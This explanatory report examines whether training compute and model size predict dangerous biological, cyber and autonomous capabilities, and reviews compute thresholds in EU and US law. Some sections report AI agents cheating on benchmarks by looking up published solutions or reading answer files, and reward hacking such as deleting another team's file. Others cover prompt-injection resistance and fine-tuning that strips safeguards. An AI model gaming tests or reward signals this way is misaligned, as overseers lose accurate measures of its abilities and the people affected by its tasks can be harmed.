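| 6-fold | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10-fold | Ho | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |
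| 60-fold | MIRI | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than physical compute, but much harder to measure. A developer can count its operations fairly easily, but to find its efficiency factor, it has to know how much compute older methods would have needed to match its new model. No developer is going to use 10^26 FLOP to train a model with outdated methods just to measure this.

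### Data, architecture or scale

If methods became ten times more efficient each year, they would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain such a large gain, because the two models are not that different in design. He suggests that much of the measured gain came from better data, and that some of it appears only in large training runs.

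In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations in architecture and training methods, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The innovations included the change from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. All of them together made training 7.9 times as compute-efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the innovations partly overlap.

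The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. This happens when two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^-0.10 for the new design and C^-0.08 for the old one, where C is training compute. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs compute proportional to C^1.25, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the new design's advantage by 10^0.25, or about 1.8.

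Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and found a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the change from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the total gain.

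If this is right, some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is one old idea yielding larger gains as compute budgets grow, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains. The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. A mixture-of-experts model trained with more compute each year gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency over an LSTM, but its advantage over a dense transformer stays at about twofold. Two developers could therefore report very different effective compute for the same model just because they chose different reference methods.

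*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) seems to overstate the evidence when it treats a single efficiency factor for all scales as conclusively shown to be wrong. The largest models in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. The 3,360-fold figure extrapolates the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the LSTM exponent would change it greatly.

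*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) reports experiments on data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not run. Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain, and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give.

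These results conflict less than they seem. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they leave out the switch to transformers, the largest source of gains in the other study. Both studies find modest gains from later changes to training methods, at least in small models. Patel and Han also point out that many of those changes helped by keeping very large runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure. Careful data filtering, by contrast, may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre text.

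Ho thinks that data and scale both matter and that neither fully explains the measured rates. Capabilities rose in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little, which is some evidence for the role of data. If better data did drive the gains, reported figures would be less useful for predicting capabilities, because a token count doesn't measure the quality of the tokens.

Efficiency estimates also depend on the test used. In Patel and Han's experiment, The Pile, a 2020s collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, appeared less efficient than the 2019 collection of ordinary web pages. Their benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and they expect coding tests would give very different numbers. An efficiency factor estimated from general benchmarks may therefore be quite wrong for a specialised ability, including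 a hazardous one.

### What a compute figure still predicts

As methods improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that capability at fixed compute rises by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, more than half of the frontier's total rise of 0.55. They also fitted a curve relating this scale to METR's time horizon, and on that curve a rise of 0.3 units triples the length of task a model can complete. If a regulator learned what models trained with 10^25 FLOP could do and did not check again for two years, its estimate of the length of task such models can complete might be too low by a factor of nine.

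OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b shows the effect over a longer period. It used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on the MMLU exam. Ho uses this comparison and the scores of other GPT models to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves twofold to fivefold a year.

Two developers using equal compute at the same time can also get different results if one has better data and methods. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can match it if its methods are ten times as efficient. That requires a lead of about two years if efficiency triples each year, or one year if it grows tenfold. The two-year lead would be hard to sustain if rivals copy each other quickly. Magic's comparison of its own recipe with open models suggests that differences of this size occur.

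Compute is still useful for ranking models, because the developers with the largest budgets also use better methods in their largest runs. If an innovation makes every run three times as efficient, all models improve and their order stays the same. If it helps large runs more, as the transformer seems to have done, the gap between large and small runs widens. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add capability only as long as a developer has enough compute to use them, so a small developer would gain nothing from the newest methods.

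So compute should rank models best when they were trained at about the same time and with similar methods. Models released close together may still be trained differently. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored higher on Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, with 2.65 to GPT-4.5's 2.09, a gap as large as a typical year of progress at the frontier.

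Regulators can correct for algorithmic progress over time more easily than for differences between developers. They could lower a compute threshold each year by an assumed rate, which is one of several changes Heim and Koessler discuss, but no schedule can adjust for a single company's undisclosed methods.

### The price of using a model

By most estimates, the cost of running AI models has fallen faster than the compute needed to train them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for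 0.04 cents a question.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors arrive. Epoch AI's earlier *AI inference price trends* found yearly declines of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score chosen.

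This differs from training efficiency and can improve without any progress in training. For example, halving Chinchilla's parameters and doubling its training tokens would leave training compute unchanged and, by the refitted formula, raise loss by only about 0.005. But the smaller model would need half as much computation to generate each token. Cheaper chips, lower profit margins and shorter answers also reduce the price.

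*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score fell fivefold to tenfold a year. To reduce the effect of competition, it limits the comparison to open models. It then divides by the fall in hardware prices and attributes the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with the 2.8-fold estimate for training and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because a threefold saving in running models is not evidence of a threefold saving in training them.

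If a regulator applied the 13-fold annual price decline to training compute, they would wrongly forecast that a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 after 11 months. At a threefold annual gain, that reduction would take 25 months. The price still matters because it determines how many attempts a user can afford.

### How soon smaller and open models catch up

According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics processor in 2025 were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures, including science questions, MMLU and users' votes between competing answers. Large open models can follow sooner. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, apparently with less training compute.

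Such short lags imply faster progress than most of the estimates above. If a small model matches a year-old frontier model with a thirtieth of the compute, the developers catching up have improved their compute efficiency thirtyfold in a year. At a threefold yearly gain, that would have taken about three years.

Distillation probably explains part of the difference. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Distillation helps developers match an existing model much more than it helps them surpass all existing models. Estimates of catch-up speed, such as MIRI's, should therefore be higher than estimates of progress at the frontier. The catch-up rate is more useful for predicting how soon a known hazardous ability will spread to developers with little compute, and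 the frontier rate for predicting when a new one will first appear.

The lag may be longer in practical ability than on benchmarks, especially if developers of open-weight models train more heavily for well-known tests, as Epoch AI suspects. Small models also have less room for factual knowledge, which may explain why their best scores rose much less on MMLU-Pro than on competition mathematics in Zhang and colleagues' study.

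## Biological, cyber and autonomous capabilities compared with model size and compute

Within one family of models, more training compute usually brings higher general scores. To find out whether it also brings more dangerous capabilities, a researcher would ideally give the same hazard test to many models with public parameter counts and training compute, then calculate the correlation. Public evaluations rarely allow this because they usually identify models by name and release date, and the companies with the most capable models seldom publish the models' size.

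Release date is a poor proxy for model size because newer models tend to have more compute, better data and more post-training. A hazard score that rises every year could reflect any of these. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers hold size fixed and change something else.

### Tests of biological knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, has 279 questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments with viruses. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the Beam model among the best performers, but cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Beam's result covers only the 107 questions that don't need images. A score of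 50 per cent on that many questions has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so a modest effect of model size could easily go unnoticed.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable parameters, it tested several models on 350 held-out SecureBio questions. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested beat the human average of 40 per cent and that OpenAI's o3 scored highest. The o3 model also came first on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, for which 19 scientists with PhDs provided the human comparison. OpenAI has published the size of gpt-oss-120b, about 117 billion parameters in total and 5 billion active, but not the size of o3, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of o3's lead comes from size.

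*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares an open model built for programming with other open models of similar general capability. The programming model scored at or below their level on two biology tests, one on finding errors in laboratory protocols and one on routine work with biological sequences. This is weak evidence that general ability carries over only partly to biology, and that a model trained mainly for something else may do worse there than its general scores suggest.

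The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Its chart of protocol writing covers bacteriology, virology and chemistry, and plots performance against release date, not parameters or compute. Performance has improved greatly since 2023, but the chart can't show how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better data and post-training.

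Size may matter here because small models can store fewer facts, and laboratory troubleshooting depends on many obscure ones. But a model can only store facts that its training text contains, and a developer can change that text without changing any of the reported figures.

### The same size with different data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and settings, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents likely to contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons, then repeated some of the remaining text to keep the token count equal.

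Their filter first checked each document against a list of 6,178 scientific terms. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 90 per cent of the collection. The stronger version discarded all the rest. In the weaker version, the researchers used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Of the versions whose compute they estimated, even the most thorough would have added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

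O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The test is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, and three other language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent without seeing the questions. The researchers therefore also reported results without the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly.

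| Model | All 1,273 questions | 868 questions that are harder to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

On the harder questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models 9 or 10, so filtering removed about half of the measurable knowledge. In a version of the test that scored each answer separately instead of showing the model all the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to reduce performance on common-sense reasoning, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

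A forecast based on parameters, tokens, compute and training settings would have been the same for all of these models. Their compute was about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 39 per cent more than 6ND gives, largely because the researchers repeated some calculations to save memory. A more accurate compute figure would not have improved the forecast, because the models differed only in which documents they were trained on.

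The gap also remained after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Attackers can typically undo those safeguards within several hundred updates. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run it could probably run it for longer. They expect good fine-tuning data to be harder to get than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

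Filtering worked much less well when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material, prevented this. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt.

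This matters because many current models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so a model that only repeats what it finds may not add much. This argument seems right for isolated facts, but it is less reassuring for a more capable model that can combine several sources and work out what they imply, which the experiment did not test.

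The models were also small and, the researchers say, weaker than other open models of similar size. A much larger filtered model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The experiment shows that training data can substantially change how much hazardous knowledge a model of a given size has, but not how large the effect would be in frontier models.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

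In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to give gpt-oss as much hazardous ability as possible, to learn what other people could do with it once the company had published its parameters. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a programming agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

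Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3 on OpenAI's hazard evaluations. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below "High" capability, the level at which it requires stronger safeguards, in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

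For a regulator, this is more useful than testing the released model as it stands, because a refusal in an ordinary test can look like a lack of ability. But it gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Somebody with better data or newer agent software might get further, and the comparison with o3 dates from August 2025. The outcome would have been very hard to predict from the parameter count, because it depended on how much the model could still learn from training aimed at the hazard, and OpenAI had to carry out that training to find out.

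### Specialised biological models

Some AI models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. A token may be a single amino acid or DNA letter, and the model may predict a protein's shape or propose a new sequence. These models can't explain a laboratory method to a beginner. The concern is that they could extend what experts can design, whereas chatbots are a concern mostly because they could give unskilled people knowledge they lack.

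Biological AI models can be far smaller than chatbots. AlphaFold 2, which transformed protein structure prediction, has fewer than 100 million parameters. ESM3, one of the larger protein models, has 98 billion parameters and took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 40 times as much. Even ESM3 would rank below DeepSeek-V3 by training compute, although neither model can do the other's tasks.

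Compute and loss give some basis for comparing the general performance of chatbots, but not for comparing a chatbot with a protein model. A loss measured on amino acids has no meaningful relation to a loss measured on English, and the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index can't be run on a protein model.

The US executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with this by setting a separate threshold for biological models. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained primarily on biological sequence data. By the usual formula, a model with 10 billion parameters would cross the lower threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens. ESM3 would have been well above it, while AlphaFold 2 was far too small to reach it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

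A lower threshold makes sense if the same amount of compute produces more hazardous ability in a biological model than in a general chatbot. But the right level depends on what the model does and which sequences it was trained on, and neither can be determined from a compute figure. The word "primarily" also leaves a gap, because a developer could train a model on a large amount of sequence data and an even larger amount of text, and only the higher threshold would apply. A chatbot working as an agent can also run a specialised model as a tool, and the training compute of either one then doesn't describe well what the two can do together.

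### Cyber ranges and hacking benchmarks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can safely try out attacks. In most ranges, the designers plant weaknesses for the attacker to find. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company network that security specialists had reviewed, with no deliberately planted route in. The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

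GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one. If the tests were equally hard and independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is probably above 75 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's below 25 per cent, so the difference between these two models is very unlikely to be due to chance.

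The cause is much less clear. OpenAI has not published the size of any of the three models, which also differ in generation and post-training. An attack on a network needs many successful steps in a row, so a moderate gain in reliability per step might have been enough. A forecaster could not have extrapolated a trend from GPT-5.6 Sol's twelve failures.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber is some evidence that specialised training can matter more than size. Flash is Google's cheaper line of models, which usually means smaller ones. *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai called Flash Cyber the company's most capable cybersecurity model and said it matched frontier models at finding and patching vulnerabilities. It scored 86.2 per cent on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 47.2 per cent on a test of patching. Google built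 it for defenders, but the ability to find flaws is also useful to attackers. These are Google's own claims, and without a published parameter count, outsiders cannot tell whether the model is smaller than frontier models, or by how much.

Hacking scores also need checking for cheating before anyone compares them with compute. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reports on 22 frontier models that the security company Dreadnode tested on 23 tasks from the Cybench benchmark. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Excluding those passes, the average success rate was 26.1 per cent. For some models, the raw score was up to five times too high.

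The strictest prompt instructions cut the measured rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four cases an instruction against cheating made it more common. Breaking into the grading system takes some skill, but not the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. If models differ in how readily they cheat, a correlation between compute and raw scores would partly reflect that tendency rather than hacking ability.

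Another way to forecast hacking ability is to extend its trend over time. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. The institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. These rates imply growth of 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold a year, so two-year forecasts based on them would differ by a factor of more than four. The next two models the institute reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. Forecasts based on release date were therefore unreliable even over a few months, and they underestimated the models' abilities.

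### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of autonomous ability is METR's time horizon, which comes from software and research tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the model's time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that anyone can rely on the model for two hours of work.

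According to a review of METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR calculated each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded, and it gave the models no time limit. Across 12 models released between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to nearly two hours for o3. This trend uses release date as the predictor, and its steady pace until 2025 partly reflects how steadily developers had been increasing compute.

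Two results from Ho, Denain and colleagues give an indirect estimate of how compute affects the time horizon. If a tenfold increase in compute with unchanged methods adds 0.39 units on their capability scale, and 0.3 units triples the time horizon, then that increase makes the horizon about four times as long. Estimating the effect of compute from the Llama 2 models gives about six times, and from Llama 3.1 about twice. The calculation relies on an index of general ability, so it is no substitute for testing agents of different sizes, but it suggests that compute matters for autonomous work and that the size of its effect is poorly known.

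Post-training matters too. OpenAI's o3 scores 4.4 points higher than o1 on Epoch AI's index, though their pretraining loss is almost the same. By Epoch's rough conversion to METR's time horizon, that difference would nearly double the length of task a model can complete.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, argues from METR's updated data that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Over two years, the faster rate gives a horizon about 11 times as long. The post links the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If that explanation is correct, the trend could change again without any visible change in parameter counts or pretraining compute.

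METR is also running short of sufficiently hard tasks. It enlarged its task set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but the newest models still failed relatively few of the tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, METR has to extrapolate the fitted curve to find the task length at which success would fall to 50 per cent, which makes the estimate very uncertain. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that METR lacks the capacity to measure every release and sometimes skips one. Regulators most need reliable data on the most capable models, but a study of compute and autonomy would have the least reliable data for those models.

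The AI Security Institute's trends report shows a similar pattern with a simpler measure. Models now complete more than 40 per cent of its hour-long software tasks, compared with under 5 per cent in late 2023. Software work is only a proxy for the abilities that cause concern, such as doing AI research without human direction, but an agent that can't complete an hour of ordinary programming is unlikely to manage weeks of research.

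### How often agents cheat

Size is an even weaker guide to propensity, or what a model tends to do. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in a task's scoring or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a file that another team was still using.

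Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
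| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent among Google's models alone. Smaller models do not consistently cheat more, if price is a rough guide to size. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, has a high rate, but GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two models, hardly ever cheats. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has the same rate as Opus 5.5, although it is larger, going by the order in which Kaplan listed them. Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Opus 5, the earlier model in the same product line.

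The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly due to chance, and a small effect of model size could go undetected. But this imprecision can't explain the gap between Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Google has not published parameter counts for these models, so nobody outside the company can rank them by size or calculate a correlation. Price is only a rough guide to size. Even if the sizes were public, differences in post-training would confound the comparison. Post-training probably influences cheating more than size does, because developers differ in how carefully they design and check their reinforcement learning tasks.

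A model can also behave well on one test and badly on another, so it has no single level of good behaviour that size might predict. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to it, despite cheating more than models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

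O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason why filtering training data affects knowledge and propensities differently. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can remove them by removing those documents. A tendency such as producing toxic text doesn't depend on precise facts, and when other researchers filtered toxic text out of the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. If this is right, even a detailed account of the pretraining data would be a better guide to what a model knows than to how it will behave.

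Only the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test have parameter counts that anyone can check, because anyone can download them. Their cheating rates ranged from 16.6 to 44.1 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among their developers. Four models are too few to establish a trend. Even cheating rates that rose or fell in perfect order of size would occur by chance one time in 12.

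## How well compute thresholds have sorted models by risk

Several laws in Europe and the United States already use a compute threshold to decide which models need extra safety measures, although the evidence on how compute relates to dangerous capabilities is still limited. Such a threshold is a classifier, so lowering it catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones.

Suppose 20 of the world's models are dangerous, including 18 of the 200 trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 14 of the 100 trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 would miss 2 dangerous models and flag 182 harmless ones, while a threshold of 10^26 would miss 6 and flag 86. The lower threshold would therefore catch 4 more dangerous models but flag 96 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is at least 24 times as bad as flagging a harmless one.

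Nobody can calculate how well compute thresholds have sorted real models by risk, because very few models have both a published compute figure and published results on the same hazard tests. The evidence is mostly individual cases and forecasts of how many models will exceed each threshold.

### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. As Heim and Koessler explain, the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

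Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission has to consider when it designates a model. The number of parameters comes first, followed by the quality or size of the training data and the training compute, which the Commission can also infer from the cost, duration or energy use of training. The other criteria are the types of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, its reach among businesses and its number of registered users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. It sets no cut-off for parameters, although a large count can support a designation. The annex doesn't specify whether to count total or active parameters.

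California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each frontier model they release. Developers that meet only the compute test have lighter duties, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Legislators added the revenue test in 2025, initially at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

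New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. As amended, New York's law also combines a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue test of $500 million. The 2023 federal executive order, now revoked, used the same compute threshold.

Under the European law, the Commission can correct either kind of error for an individual model. California has no comparable procedure, but its Department of Technology must report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions need to change.

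### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure currently available for choosing which models regulators should look at first. A developer can estimate it before training begins, while there is still time to prepare tests and security, and calculate it cheaply afterwards. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works.

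Heim and Koessler also consider compute thresholds hard to evade. With a given architecture and training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold will get a weaker model, which is probably less dangerous too. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute over time, but Heim and Koessler see this as gradual progress rather than evasion.

Compute also indicates how much a training run costs, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at Meta's speed of about 400 trillion operations per second per chip and the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which many well-funded startups could pay.

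Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to make developers notify the regulator and evaluate their models. The evaluation results, not compute, would determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. A regulator could require some precautions in advance, as long as it could lift them if they proved unnecessary.

When a compute threshold decides which models get evaluated, its most important errors are the dangerous models it misses, because the evaluations will clear the harmless models it flags.

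*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, responds to critics who would drop compute thresholds and regulate models by their actual risks. It argues that regulators would then have to demand expensive hazard tests for every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly be dangerous, and that startups would suffer most. It adds that the proposed alternatives, such as the number of users, demonstrated impact or money spent, are even less closely related to performance than compute is, and that regulators can measure many of them only after release.

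The point about timing is persuasive for users and impact, but it doesn't apply to spending, which a developer knows as early as it knows its compute. The article also gives no correlations to support its ranking of the measures. General benchmark scores are another alternative, which a developer can obtain before release at far less expense than a full set of hazard tests, but only after training the model.

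The article also based its case for compute on the observation, reasonable in 2024, that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It suggested setting a threshold between GPT-4's training compute and the amount expected for GPT-5. But GPT-5 then outscored GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute.

### The case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, citing the gains from better data and post-training and the difficulty of predicting particular abilities from scaling laws. She concluded that fixed thresholds, as governments were using them, would probably fail to reduce risk.

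One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed the older Falcon model with 180 billion. By the usual formula, Falcon also took about five times as much compute to train. Ranking models by compute can therefore put them in the wrong order. However, these two models came from different years, and both were well below 10^25 FLOP, so each law would have treated them the same way.

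If governments use a compute threshold, Hooker would prefer one that moves with the distribution of current models and is combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler reply that she identifies real problems but pays too little attention to what a threshold is for, and misdescribes the rules that already use one. They accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, which is what most of her evidence shows, but think it can still be good enough for choosing which models to test. Whether it is depends on how many dangerous models it leaves out.

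In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have regulated AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. He questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation at all, rather than on an evaluation of its actual risks.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Governor Newsom convened, objected that training requirements keep changing and that a definition based on compute ignores how people use a model. It accepted compute as an easy first screen, to be used along with early risk evaluations and assessments of a model's effects after release. A few months later, SB 53 adopted a compute test and a revenue test. The revenue test spares small companies, but it doesn't take into account risk evaluations or effects after release.

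An early review by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded California's threshold in October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, even though a US government testing centre had found them much easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Compute was unlikely to predict this difference in safeguards, but the difference still matters for sorting models by risk.

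### How many models the thresholds will catch

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper and developers use more of it. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. If a legislature sets a threshold at the level of today's largest runs, the largest runs little more than three years later will use a hundred times that much compute.

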